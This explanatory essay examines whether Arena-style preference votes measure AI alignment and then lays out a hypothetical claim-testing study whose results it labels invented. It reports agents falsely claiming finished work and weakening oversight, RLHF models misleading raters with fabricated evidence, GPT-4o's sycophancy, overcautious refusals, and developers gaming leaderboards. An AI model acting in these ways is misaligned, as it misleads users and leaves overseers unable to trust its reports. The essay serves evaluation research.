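For its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, Arena dropped head-to-head comparisons. Each user works with one agent, and the site picks the model at random. It then measures how the session went and scores each model by how far its average result is above or below the mean of all the models' averages. If three models complete 70, 60 and 50 per cent of their tasks, the mean is 60 and their scores are +10, 0 and −10. Random assignment means that no model gets an easier set of users or tasks, except by chance.

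The ranking began with five signals. Three came from the user: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether they accepted its response to a correction. The other two, from the agent's working environment, were how many attempts it took to recover from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

This design has clear advantages over a vote on two finished answers. Users judge work they wanted done, often after several rounds of corrections, and a failed command counts against the agent even if the user never sees it. Random assignment also makes the comparison between models fair, but the agent that lied about its tests could still do well on all five signals. A user who believes the report will mark the task as a success, praise the agent and have nothing to correct. An agent that never runs the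 tests also avoids any failed commands they might have produced.

As of 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) used task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and the reliability of commands, and listed alignment as a separate ranking. Arena introduced that ranking, the Arena Alignment Index, on 8 October with results for 27 models from 90,000 real agent sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index covers three kinds of misconduct: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

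All three are hard to see in a final message, and two of them can make that message look better. Detecting them requires comparing what the agent reported with what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to do this. The researchers first read individual sessions to find recurring problems and settled on two. These were "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than the log supports, and weakening the oversight or review of its work. They then wrote a rubric and validated an AI judge that applied it to every session. The judge can read millions of words that no human panel would, although it may share some blind spots with the agents it judges.

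IT之家 reports that OpenAI models took the top places in the first alignment ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Six weeks later, a Claude Fable model led Arena's coding ranking by 107 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting came second. The two rankings may have covered different versions of Fable, and sixth and ninth out of 27 are still good placings. But a buyer who assumed that the best coding agent was also the best behaved would have chosen differently from one who checked both rankings.

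The index is better suited to measuring common misconduct than rare disasters. If Arena divided its 90,000 sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times per model, which is enough to reveal the problem but far too few to rank two models on it.

### The public's favourite, under pressure

Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, has also tested alignment directly, so we can compare the two results for the same model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human correction. In one scenario, a user presents a business with flawed economics, then claims to have experience at a startup accelerator after the model points out the flaw. The model passes if it maintains its criticism instead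 of giving way to the claimed authority. Some scenarios continue with harder follow-up messages only if the model's first reply shows weakness.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and 4 or higher counted as a pass. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first, passing 90.0 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favourite in HUMAINE, passed 62.4 per cent and came 14th.

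Gemini ranks low partly because of its age, since ten of the 13 models above it came out later, in the second half of 2025. Of the other three, Qwen3 235B and GPT-4o passed 65.6 and 64.0 per cent, close enough to Gemini that chance could explain the difference. Claude 4 Sonnet, from the same generation as Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 79.9 per cent. Mistral's results also hint that the two rankings differ. Its Magistral Medium was the favourite of young Americans in HUMAINE, while three other Mistral models took the last three places in the alignment test. Neither comparison is enough to estimate a correlation, but they make it hard to treat HUMAINE's ranking as a substitute for the test.

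One weakness of the test is that a Claude model was the judge and Claude models took the top two places, although Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism and found very little. To validate the judge, they asked 50 people with AI experience to score 50 of the conversations, with five people on each. The average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84. The judge's explanations are less trustworthy than its scores, because the specific failings it marked did not closely match those marked by a majority of the people, with agreement of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

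The human raters also agreed fairly well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73), and they agreed most on the outright failures. The sample included 20 conversations that the judge had scored as clear passes or failures, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the result suggests that people can recognise misconduct when a scenario provokes it and they have a list of criteria for what to look for. HUMAINE's raters usually had neither, which may partly explain why they called so many safety comparisons ties.

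A scripted test also loses value if the model detects that it is being tested. Arena argued in its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed tests stop working at that point. People rated the plausibility of 100 of the scenarios at 3.86 out of 5, so some may look like tests to a model as well. Real sessions avoid much of this problem, but the tester can't choose what the user asks for.

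### What users do notice

Voters can see much of what matters for alignment. An assistant that is faithful to its user has to understand the request and do what the user asked, and the user knows better than any outside expert what that was. If someone asks for a firm but polite letter to a landlord and gets an apology, they can tell without a specialist's help that the assistant has failed them.

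Users also readily penalise needless refusals. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how various faults affected people's overall scores, refusing to answer had the strongest effect, and Arena reports that refusals do badly in its votes. Direct tests can miss this fault, because an assistant can raise its score on many safety tests, and on a factuality audit, by declining to answer. Refusing can also leave users at risk, since a person with kidney disease who gets no answer about ibuprofen may take it anyway.

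Users also catch many plain errors, such as a program that crashes, a summary that mentions someone who wasn't in the document, or an answer that contradicts itself. The two students who checked Arena answers with a search engine favoured the visitors' preferred model more strongly than the visitors did. The correlation between preference and factuality is weak but positive.

Petrova and Burden found some evidence that these visible qualities may also be a guide to the hidden ones. Models that behaved well in one category tended to behave well in the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. They describe this as a general alignment factor. If this pattern holds up, an assistant that is honest where users can check is more likely to be honest where they can't.

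However, the argument has a gap because the factor connects scores on tests designed to measure alignment, while a win rate mixes the visible parts of alignment with style, length and agreeableness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest how much that mixture can obscure. Self-preservation was also an exception to the pattern, since models that scored higher on it tended to have lower general alignment. All the scenarios took place in conversations that a judge could read, so they can't establish how a model behaves when it leaves no record.

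Preference evidence is therefore most useful for detecting assistants that are safe only because they are useless, and for finding faults that users can see for themselves. If an assistant loses comparisons because it refuses requests or ignores instructions, it has an alignment problem. But a high win rate rules out few alignment problems, because a dishonest assistant can be pleasant, responsive and clear.

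### Asking people to vote on safety

Some of these difficulties come from asking ordinary visitors a general question about ordinary prompts. TSArena (The Safety Arena), a public site, changes the question and the prompts. It gives two anonymous models the same adversarial prompt, such as an attempt to get instructions for a scam, and visitors vote on which model handled the situation better.

TSArena's choice of prompts deals with much of the rarity problem. A visitor to a general site may never ask anything that could lead to serious harm, but every comparison on TSArena gives both models a chance to misbehave. The question voters are asked is also clear enough that nicer headings aren't a reasonable basis for a vote, though they will influence some voters. Voters see both replies together, so they can reward a model that declines the harmful part of a request and still helps with the rest,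 which a simple pass-or-fail test may not capture.

An early version had 500 comparisons across 12 categories, including privacy, self-harm, financial fraud and medical misinformation, or about 42 per category. With one vote per comparison and only two models, the margin of error within a category would be about 15 percentage points. Ranking many models would divide those votes further.

The site's designers acknowledge that voters may prefer a confident-sounding refusal to a more thoughtful one. Voters are also better at judging some categories than others. Most can tell whether a reply to someone in distress is cold or dismissive, but far fewer can tell whether a partial answer about a dangerous chemical reveals the critical step. On prompts like that, voters who choose the "safer" model may only be choosing the one that sounded more careful.

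TSArena also compares replies, so it can't detect an agent that gives an impeccable refusal and then carries out the task, or one that promises to leave a file alone and then deletes it. Testers need a log of the agent's actions to detect these failures.

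## What happens when developers compete for the votes?

Suppose several companies build assistants without ever seeing a vote. The more capable assistants will probably win more comparisons, because skill helps them give answers people like, so a high win rate is some evidence of skill. Now suppose the companies learn that a high ranking brings customers, and one of them can gain a point of win rate with either a month's work on accuracy or a day's work on a warmer tone. If it works on tone, the extra votes are no evidence of accuracy, and anyone who still judges skill by win rate in the same way will overrate the assistant. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

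Developers can test several variants and publish the most popular, tune a model to voters' tastes, or train it on people's approval.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good variants of a model on a comparison site and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true strength plus random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score overstates the model's strength by about one and a half standard errors.

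| Variants tested | Standard errors of inflation | Points at 1,000 votes each | Points at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The point figures assume votes without ties and evenly matched opponents. A 17-point lead means a win rate of only 52.4 per cent, but it can be worth several places in a crowded ranking. The usual margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of several variants. The true strength falls below the 95 per cent interval 2.5 per cent of the time when a developer tests one variant, and 22 per cent of the time when it picks the best of ten.

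*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this with two equally good systems, one of which got more attempts. Reporting that system's best result inflated its score by 1.5 percentage points with three attempts and 4.0 points with fifty, almost exactly the growth that chance predicts. Some inflation occurs even without private testing, because the top-ranked model has probably had some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that sorting models by score favours lucky ones even when the test questions are new to all of them.

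On a fixed test, similar variants tend to get the same questions wrong, which limits the gain from trying many. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can be equivalent to as few as 5 independent attempts or as many as 19. Identical variants would all get the same score, so trying more than one would gain nothing. On Arena, however, different visitors judge each entry on different prompts, so even identical models can get different scores.

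### Two names for one model

Researchers at the AI developer Cohere and several universities tried this for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so visitors may really have liked one more than the other.

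The researchers also found 27 private models from Meta on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. They identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. Developers could withdraw a variant without publishing its score.

Arena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

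| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few large companies could test many private variants | Any developer can, if there is capacity. The policy had been public since March 2024, and Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025 |
| Picking the best variant can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive |
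| Identical models received different scores | Their margins of error overlap |
| Open models received under 9 per cent of the data | They received 40.9 per cent if models with downloadable weights count as open |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of Arena's voters |

Arena's 11 points is a much more plausible estimate of pure luck than 100, and it is close to the 14 in the table of variants. The paper describes its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. The researchers put fully open-source models at 8.9 per cent and models with downloadable weights at 29.7 per cent. Their sum is close to Arena's figure.

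In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena adds that a simulation like this mixes luck with real differences between variants. It argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if "best" means best liked, but choosing the best-liked variant also selects for or against other qualities, depending on how they correlate with popularity. If ten variants differ in both popularity and honesty, and the correlation is 0.3, the most popular will on average be 0.46 standard deviations more honest than the typical variant, or 0.46 less honest if the correlation is −0.3. Collecting more votes would identify the most popular variant more reliably but wouldn't change the correlation.

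Arena promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. It also said that if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, it would label a score provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy calls such scores preliminary and drops the ten-model threshold. If the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point inflation to about 7 points.

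The researchers had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. Under the current policy, developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, so readers can't tell how much selection went into a score. Yang and Chen's method calculates how many hidden attempts it would take to make a published lead statistically insignificant, but many leads are too small to be significant even without any. On a leaderboard of fixed tests, this was true of 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models.

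### The Maverick that people voted for

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 points on Arena. That put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that Meta had released a different version. Meta said it had been experimenting.

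Arena said in a statement on 8 April, which Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd on Arena as of 12 April. The Decoder cautions that many models' scores were close together, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in preference.

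Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He said the results were "fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Readers took one model's score as evidence about another, which Arena has since tried to prevent. If a developer's model joins the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Meta could have satisfied that rule by releasing the experimental version. The score would then have applied to the released model, but readers would still have had to work out how much of its popularity came from style. Arena's style adjustment helps with length and formatting, but developers can also tune qualities that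 it doesn't measure.

### Learning what voters like

Developers need examples to learn voters' tastes, and some get many more than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of Arena's data, respectively. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, so the company learns more if it enters more variants or Arena shows its models more often. Arena's current policy also provides for giving developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

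The researchers estimated how much such data helps by training three versions of a small model on the same number of examples, with a different share from Arena in each. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
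| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena is right that an AI judge chose these winners, so the experiment doesn't show how human votes would have changed. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match might weaken for a model trained on Arena's data. The lack of improvement on MMLU suggests that the gains were specific to the kind of request Arena's visitors make. Some of those gains could still be real. If visitors often ask for help with Python, a model that gets better at Python is more useful to them.

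Arena defends the practice more broadly. In a response quoted by The Decoder, it says that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is often true for tone and layout, but when people can't check the answers, a model can also suit their preferences by being more convincing when it is wrong.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval has that effect. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training with a reward model described earlier. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience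 had ten minutes to judge each program.

For the reading task, the team used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, it rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. After training, people's approval rate for the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the accuracy of that work barely changed.

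| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is higher than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The trained models produced more believable fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

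A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left the model unable to work out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In reruns of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

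Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Training on the Arena-based reward now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, without falling as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, though probably not all of it. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

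Wen and colleagues defended the design in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that many developers cut long texts to save computing power and that people with limited time can't check a long source either. The published error rates are still a poor guide to what ordinary training does. But the flawed setup resembles a real situation, where a visitor asks about a drug interaction, can't check the answer and votes for whichever reply sounds better. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval can improve accuracy when the model and its judge have the relevant facts, and may mostly make the model more persuasive when they don't.

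Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Developers usually reward answers that people like while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>, rescaled so that the total is 1, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to flatter or to be frank, and raters prefer flattery 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, flattery then earns ln(1.5), or about 0.41, more reward than frankness. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery become 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model flatters 98 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that stops agreement with the user from increasing during training but otherwise keeps the model as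 close as possible to the usual result.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

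The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version. It says such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update, but OpenAI didn't give figures or say which of the three measures were favourable.

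Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched the model because of the favourable numbers, despite a few people's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to:

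- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a model first.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem, because the update had trained the model on the same kind of approval that the test measured. The experts were at least looking for something other than approval. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys being told to quit their job might press thumbs-up today and regret the advice a month later.

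### What fresh prompts and blind votes prevent

Arena's defenders can fairly reply that its votes are harder to game than a fixed test, because developers can't train a model on questions that visitors haven't asked yet. Voters also aren't shown the models' names before they vote, so a famous name doesn't help. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also shows that voters and developers can manipulate rankings like Arena's even when the organisers act in good faith.

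Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for selection by luck. A variant that was chosen because of a lucky run of visitors will lose its advantage as new ones vote, particularly if the site discards the votes the developer used to choose it. But new votes won't help if people like the variant for bad reasons, because new voters will probably like it for the same reasons.

New conversations and hidden model names protect much less against tuning and training on approval. A model can bring a cheerful tone, a thorough-looking layout or a habit of agreeing with the user to conversations it has never seen, and hiding its name doesn't hide any of these. The people in OpenAI's A/B test were also having new conversations, and the results favoured the update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

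## How should a comparison be run if it is to support a claim about alignment?

After OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a company would be unwise to claim that its new assistant is "more honest" than its old one just because users like it more. User votes can still support part of the claim if the company decides beforehand which part. Food advertisers have long worked this way, because a rival can challenge a claim like "tastes better than brand X" before an industry body or in court. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2022) therefore calls for everyone involved, including the marketing and legal teams, to agree on a claim's wording before testing starts.

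### Taking "more honest" apart

An honest assistant admits what it doesn't know, makes few false statements and sticks to a correct answer when the user objects. A new version could improve on one of these and get worse on another, and raters can't judge all three, so the company tests each separately.

| Part of the claim | How the company tests it |
|---|---|
| More open about what it doesn't know | Raters compare answers from the two assistants |
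| Fewer false statements | Fact-checkers and subject experts examine a sample of the same answers |
| Gives way less often to a user who is wrong | Scripted conversations in which the user disputes a correct answer |

Raters see two answers and choose which is "more open about what it doesn't know", or call a tie. They can justify that choice by pointing to words in the answers. Asking "Which is more honest?" would be riskier, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

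The new assistant could win this vote by hedging everything, so the company also needs evidence that it is no less helpful than the old one. ASTM advises against asking several questions about the same pair of samples, since the first choice may influence the later answers. The company therefore asks a second panel about helpfulness.

The company will call the new assistant "more honest" only if it does better on all three parts. According to ASTM's claim guide, an all-or-nothing rule like this needs no correction for multiple tests. If the company could instead advertise whichever part succeeded, three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, would have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false claim. The company therefore tests any narrower claim at a threshold of 1.7 per cent, a third of the usual 5.

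If every test must succeed, and three independent tests each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of the planned size (80 per cent power), all three will detect such improvements only about half the time.

### How many raters?

The company decides that the smallest lead worth detecting is 55 per cent of the decided votes. The number of independent votes it needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.05² = 784

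where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, 0.25 is the variance of a single vote near an even split, and 0.05 is the lead over that split. ASTM's 2012 table gives 620 for the same lead and power, because it assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a lead in one direction only. The company chooses a two-sided test because it would also want to know if the new assistant were less open.

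Each rater will judge four pairs. If votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1.3 times as many votes as it would if all votes were independent, or about 1,020 decided votes from 255 raters. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, it needs about 1,275 comparisons from 319 raters, and it recruits 340 in case it has to exclude some. To detect a win rate of 52.5 per cent of decided votes instead, it would need four times as many comparisons.

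The raters are chatbot users in Britain, recruited with quotas for age. ASTM's guide recommends screening out people who work in advertising or in the industry under test, so the company turns away anyone employed by an AI developer.

The comparison uses 1,360 questions on health, money and law, taken from real conversations with the users' permission. Each question appears only once per panel, so no two votes in a panel share a prompt, which avoids a second source of clustering.

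### Four weeks of sessions

Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion. They also suggest practice rounds, and short sessions to limit fatigue. After a pilot, the company runs the study over four weeks with 85 new raters a week. Each rater does a practice round, then makes six comparisons: four between the new and old assistants, one of an identical pair and one of a fixed control pair. A week later, they judge one of these pairs again with the answers on opposite sides.

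The 1,360 main comparisons cost £612 in raters' pay, at three minutes each and £9 an hour, the rate in the HUMAINE study. The controls cost nearly as much.

| Control | Extra pay | What it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded labels | None | Prevents votes for a familiar name, or for whatever is new |
| Balanced order | None | Prevents position from favouring either assistant |
| Identical pair | £153 | Reveals how often raters state a preference between two answers from one assistant |
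| Swapped repeat | About £200 | Reveals raters who change their minds or keep choosing the same side |
| Fixed control pair | £153 | Reveals drift between weeks and misunderstanding of the question |

The repeat costs more because the company pays for five minutes so that returning raters have time to reread the instructions, and it assumes that 80 per cent will return.

For the fixed control pair, the company takes an answer in which the assistant admits it lacks some information, and makes a copy without that admission. The company therefore knows the correct choice in advance, much as Yang and colleagues knew which legal documents came from the instruction to write excellent work. If most raters choose the edited copy, they have misunderstood the question. But with about 80 usable votes a week, this control would reliably reveal only a large drift, because the margin of error on the difference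 between two weeks is about 12 percentage points.

Blinding can go too far, and ASTM warns against disguises that change the product, such as grinding up a breakfast cereal to hide its shape. The company replaces the assistants' names with random three-digit codes, as ASTM advises, and removes any mention of the names from the answers. It leaves the formatting alone, even though some raters might recognise an assistant by it.

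The company also has to test the product it will sell. If an advertiser tests food from a pilot plant, ASTM asks for further evidence that the claim holds for the factory version. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick would have failed such a check. To make the comparison fair, the company should also run the old assistant with its usual settings and search tools. ASTM similarly forbids comparing a fresh product with one near its expiry date.

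### Decisions to make before the first vote

ASTM describes claim testing as confirmatory, which means that it tests a claim already on paper instead of searching the results for one. The company publishes its analysis plan before recruiting anyone:

- Ties don't count towards the win rate, but the report gives their number.
- The company excludes anyone who finishes the first session in under five minutes. It keeps people who state a preference between identical pairs, since most people do.
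- It calculates margins of error by resampling whole raters, which allows for clustering.
- It reports the win rate with and without an adjustment for length. The unadjusted figure decides the claim, because admitting a gap takes extra words.
- It makes no claims about subgroups.

Researchers need to state their rule for ties because there is no standard one. According to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, ASTM's treatment of "no preference" changed between 1998 and 2016. Under the 1998 guide, interviewers asked a forced-choice question but accepted "no preference" as an answer.

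The rule against subgroup claims removes the temptation to search subgroups for a success when the overall result is disappointing. Someone who tested ten subgroups would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one spurious success.

### Testing for "no less helpful"

An ordinary significance test can't show that two assistants are equally helpful, because it can miss a real difference, especially in a small study. Suppose 100 people vote and 48 find the new assistant more helpful. The result isn't significantly different from an even split, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 38 to 58 per cent, so the new assistant could be clearly worse.

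An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company, which must first state the largest difference it would accept, say five points either side of 50 per cent. It can then claim equivalence only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent. The interval is 90 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests, one against each limit, each with a 5 per cent error rate.

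The company doesn't mind if the new assistant is more helpful, so a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower limit, is enough. If the assistants are equally helpful, about 620 independent votes give an 80 per cent chance of passing. A full equivalence test would need about 860 for the same chance.

ASTM's standard for food preference tests has become stricter about claims of parity. The 2012 edition allowed researchers to conclude parity when a sufficiently sensitive test found no significant preference. Under the 2025 edition, a company that reformulates a product must start by assuming that the new version is substantially less popular, and then reject that assumption. ASTM also warns that failing to show a difference doesn't necessarily mean the products are similar.

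Choosing the margin is a matter of judgement, and a generous margin makes the test easy to pass. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company would need only about 155 independent votes. With a large enough study, it could then label an assistant "no less helpful" even if that assistant lost by 59% to 41%.

### The results

After exclusions, each panel has 320 raters and 1,280 main comparisons. All the figures are invented.

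| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| More open: decided votes for the new assistant | 584 of 1,024, or 57% (95% interval 54 to 60) |
| More open: ties | 256 of 1,280 (20%) |
| More open, adjusted for length | 55% (51 to 59) |
| Identical pairs: ties | 122 of 320 (38%) |
| Identical pairs: left-hand answer chosen | 104 of 198 decided votes (53%) |
| Swapped repeats: same answer chosen | 182 of 256 (71%) |
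| Fixed control pair: correct choice, by week | 65, 63, 66 and 62 of 80 |
| More helpful: decided votes for the new assistant | 515 of 1,050, or 49% (90% interval 46 to 52) |
| Expert audit: answers with a serious false statement | New 51 of 300 (17%), old 54 of 300 (18%) |
| Expert audit: accurate answer judged more open, where only one of the two had a serious false statement | 27 of 52 decided votes |
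| Scripted tests: gave way to a user who was wrong | New 85 of 500 (17%), old 120 of 500 (24%) |

The controls suggest the votes are a reasonable measure of how open the assistants seem. Most raters understood the question, kept roughly steady standards, and showed little sign of favoring one side overall. They also called fewer ties between the new and old assistants than between two answers from the same assistant, so they were probably noticing a real difference. Length may account for about two points of the seven-point lead.

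The new assistant passes the helpfulness test because the interval stays above 45 per cent. It also does 7 points better in the scripted conversations, with an interval of roughly 2 to 12, which meets the stricter threshold for a narrower claim.

But the audit shows no clear improvement in accuracy. If 33 pairs had a serious false statement only in the old assistant's answer and 30 only in the new one's, the interval for the change runs from 4 percentage points worse to 6 better. In the pairs where only one answer had such a statement, raters judged the accurate answer to be more open about its gaps only about half the time, so seeming open was evidently little guide to accuracy.

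At most, these results support a claim like "In blind comparisons, British chatbot users more often picked our new assistant than our old one as more open about what it didn't know (57 per cent of decided votes, with 20 per cent ties), and in scripted tests the new assistant gave way less often to users who were wrong." They don't support "Our new assistant is more honest than our old one", because the company has no good evidence that the new assistant makes fewer false statements. The study also didn't examine whether either assistant reports truthfully on its work as an agent.

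Even the supported claim is only comparative. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026) notes that a preferred product may still be unacceptable. Here, the new assistant made a serious false statement in about one answer in six.

### Paying for a better audit

The audit is the study's weak point. Checking 300 pairs cost £6,000, at 20 minutes a pair and £60 an hour, which was several times what the raters earned. The company would have needed to check about 650 pairs, for £13,000, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point improvement in accuracy. Expert time is expensive in real studies too. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or roughly $16 each.

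*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a cheaper design in which an AI judge rates every answer and people rate only a subsample. The human ratings remain the standard, and the AI ratings help make the estimate more precise. Kim works out how many ratings of each kind a study needs for a given statistical power, and recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answer where the AI judge predicts them poorly. The company could have an AI system check all 1,280 pairs and concentrate its experts on pairs about drug interactions, say, if the AI made most of its mistakes there.

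### Where food testing is a poor guide

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the new assistant admits a gap in its knowledge on 70 per cent of runs and the old one on 50 per cent. In a single pair of answers, only the new one will admit the gap 35 per cent of the time, and only the old one will 15 per cent of the time. If the company showed one pair to 1,000 raters, it would learn a lot about that pair but very little about the assistants, so it needs fresh answers to many questions.

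Taste tests also have no close equivalent to the choice of questions, because everyone tries the same drink. ASTM recommends that advertisers name specific rivals unless their test covers brands with at least 85 per cent of the national market. An AI company could choose prompts that cover most of what its users ask, but a dangerous failure may occur only in the few per cent of conversations left out.

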